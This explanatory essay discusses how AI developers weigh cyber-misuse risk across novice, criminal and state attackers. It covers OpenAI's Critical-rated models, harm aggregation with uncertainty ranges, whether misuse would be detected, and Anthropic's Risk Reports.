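OpenAI considers the user when it decides who gets access. In November, it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted security customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The Insider reported that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI used, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Both models are rated Critical, but the risk from each depends on whether attackers can get past the vetting and the safeguards.

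### Many small attackers or one large one?

Assessors disagree about whether a small uplift to many attackers is worse than a large uplift to one. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the question open. It contrasts two cases. In the first, many novices together upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In the second, a single attacker becomes able to carry out one very large attack.

The best reason to worry about large numbers of novice attackers is that the same defenders have to respond to all of them. Only a limited number of people can investigate intrusions and restore systems, and many minor attacks could use up their time. A threshold based on how much AI helps one person could miss this combined effect, because each novice's uplift might look acceptable alone.

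A single huge loss is more worrying than many small losses with the same total, mainly because people cope with it less well. Insurance can spread a hundred thousand losses of $10,000, but a long power cut that causes a single $1 billion loss could also kill people and disrupt everything that depends on electricity. The two cases count equally in a plain sum of expected harm, so an assessor who cares about the difference has to give large incidents extra weight.

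Highly skilled attackers should be included in the combined judgement, even if the Forum is right that they may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. In the worked example, the state's chance of success doesn't improve, yet the state accounts for most of the extra harm because each of its operations does so much damage.

The combined judgement also depends on how soon misuse would be noticed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that companies host themselves, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a fairly good argument about novices, who make many attempts and are bad at hiding. It is weaker for states, whose operations may go unnoticed for years,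 and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw.

A developer that hosts its own model can therefore correct some mistakes about novices after release, but it has to be more careful beforehand about an attacker who could do great harm before anyone noticed.

The same commentary criticises OpenAI's High threshold for requiring automation, because AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. The threshold could therefore be reached too late to flag the risk from skilled attackers, who can combine partial AI help with their own abilities.

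### Are the estimates good enough to add up?

The argument against numerical risk thresholds is that estimates of future risk are too uncertain. Adding up harm also depends on estimating real risk from a model's test results, and the Frontier Model Forum regards how to do that as an open question.

Replacing the invented figures with ranges shows how uncertain the total is. Suppose AI lets the state run between 2 and 40 extra operations a year, and each success does between $10 million and $1 billion of harm. The extra harm is then between $13 million and $26 billion. For criminal groups, 500 to 2,000 attempts, with harm of $300,000 to $3 million per success, give a range of about $9 million to $350 million. The ranges overlap, so the assessor can't be sure that the state is the larger problem. A single total of $1.4 billion would suggest far more certainty than anyone has.

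Records of past attacks may not show whether a risk estimate is right. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But there is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without such an attack, so a decade without one would be little evidence for or against the 1% estimate. Records are more useful for novices and criminal groups, whose attacks are frequent enough to count.

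Precise-looking numbers are also easy to manipulate. A developer that wants to release a model could choose a low harm figure for state attackers, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

The case for using numbers is that a decision made without them still weighs the attackers against one another. A policy that covers only novices gives states a weight of zero, but nobody has to defend that weight because it is unstated. Writing down the estimates lets critics see which assumption they disagree with. In the example, the estimates also show that the most useful research would be on how many extra operations the state would run and what damage they would do.

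Even a very wide range can be enough for a decision. With the lowest figures for both attackers, the extra harm is about $22 million, so the model fails a $20 million limit on total extra harm wherever the true values fall in their ranges. The same ranges are too wide to show whether it would pass a limit of $1 billion. An assessor therefore needs better estimates only when the range includes the limit.

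When the range of harm estimated for an attacker extends both below and above that attacker's limit, someone has to decide how to treat the uncertainty. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Applied to harm, the same rule would compare the top of each attacker's range with that attacker's limit. This is cautious, but a range that runs up to $26 billion would exceed almost any limit, so the developer would have to narrow it before releasing anything. A less strict rule could use a high but plausible estimate, such as one that the assessor thinks the true value has only a 10% chance of exceeding.

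Companies currently rely more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) announced that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Its policy requires an analysis of each threat, an overall assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, but not a numerical total. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little.

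A cyber assessment could follow the same structure with attackers in place of threats. It would give separate ranges for novices, criminal groups and states, compare each range with that group's limit, and then explain the overall decision. A rough sum would help show whether the combined result is unacceptable even when each result is acceptable alone.
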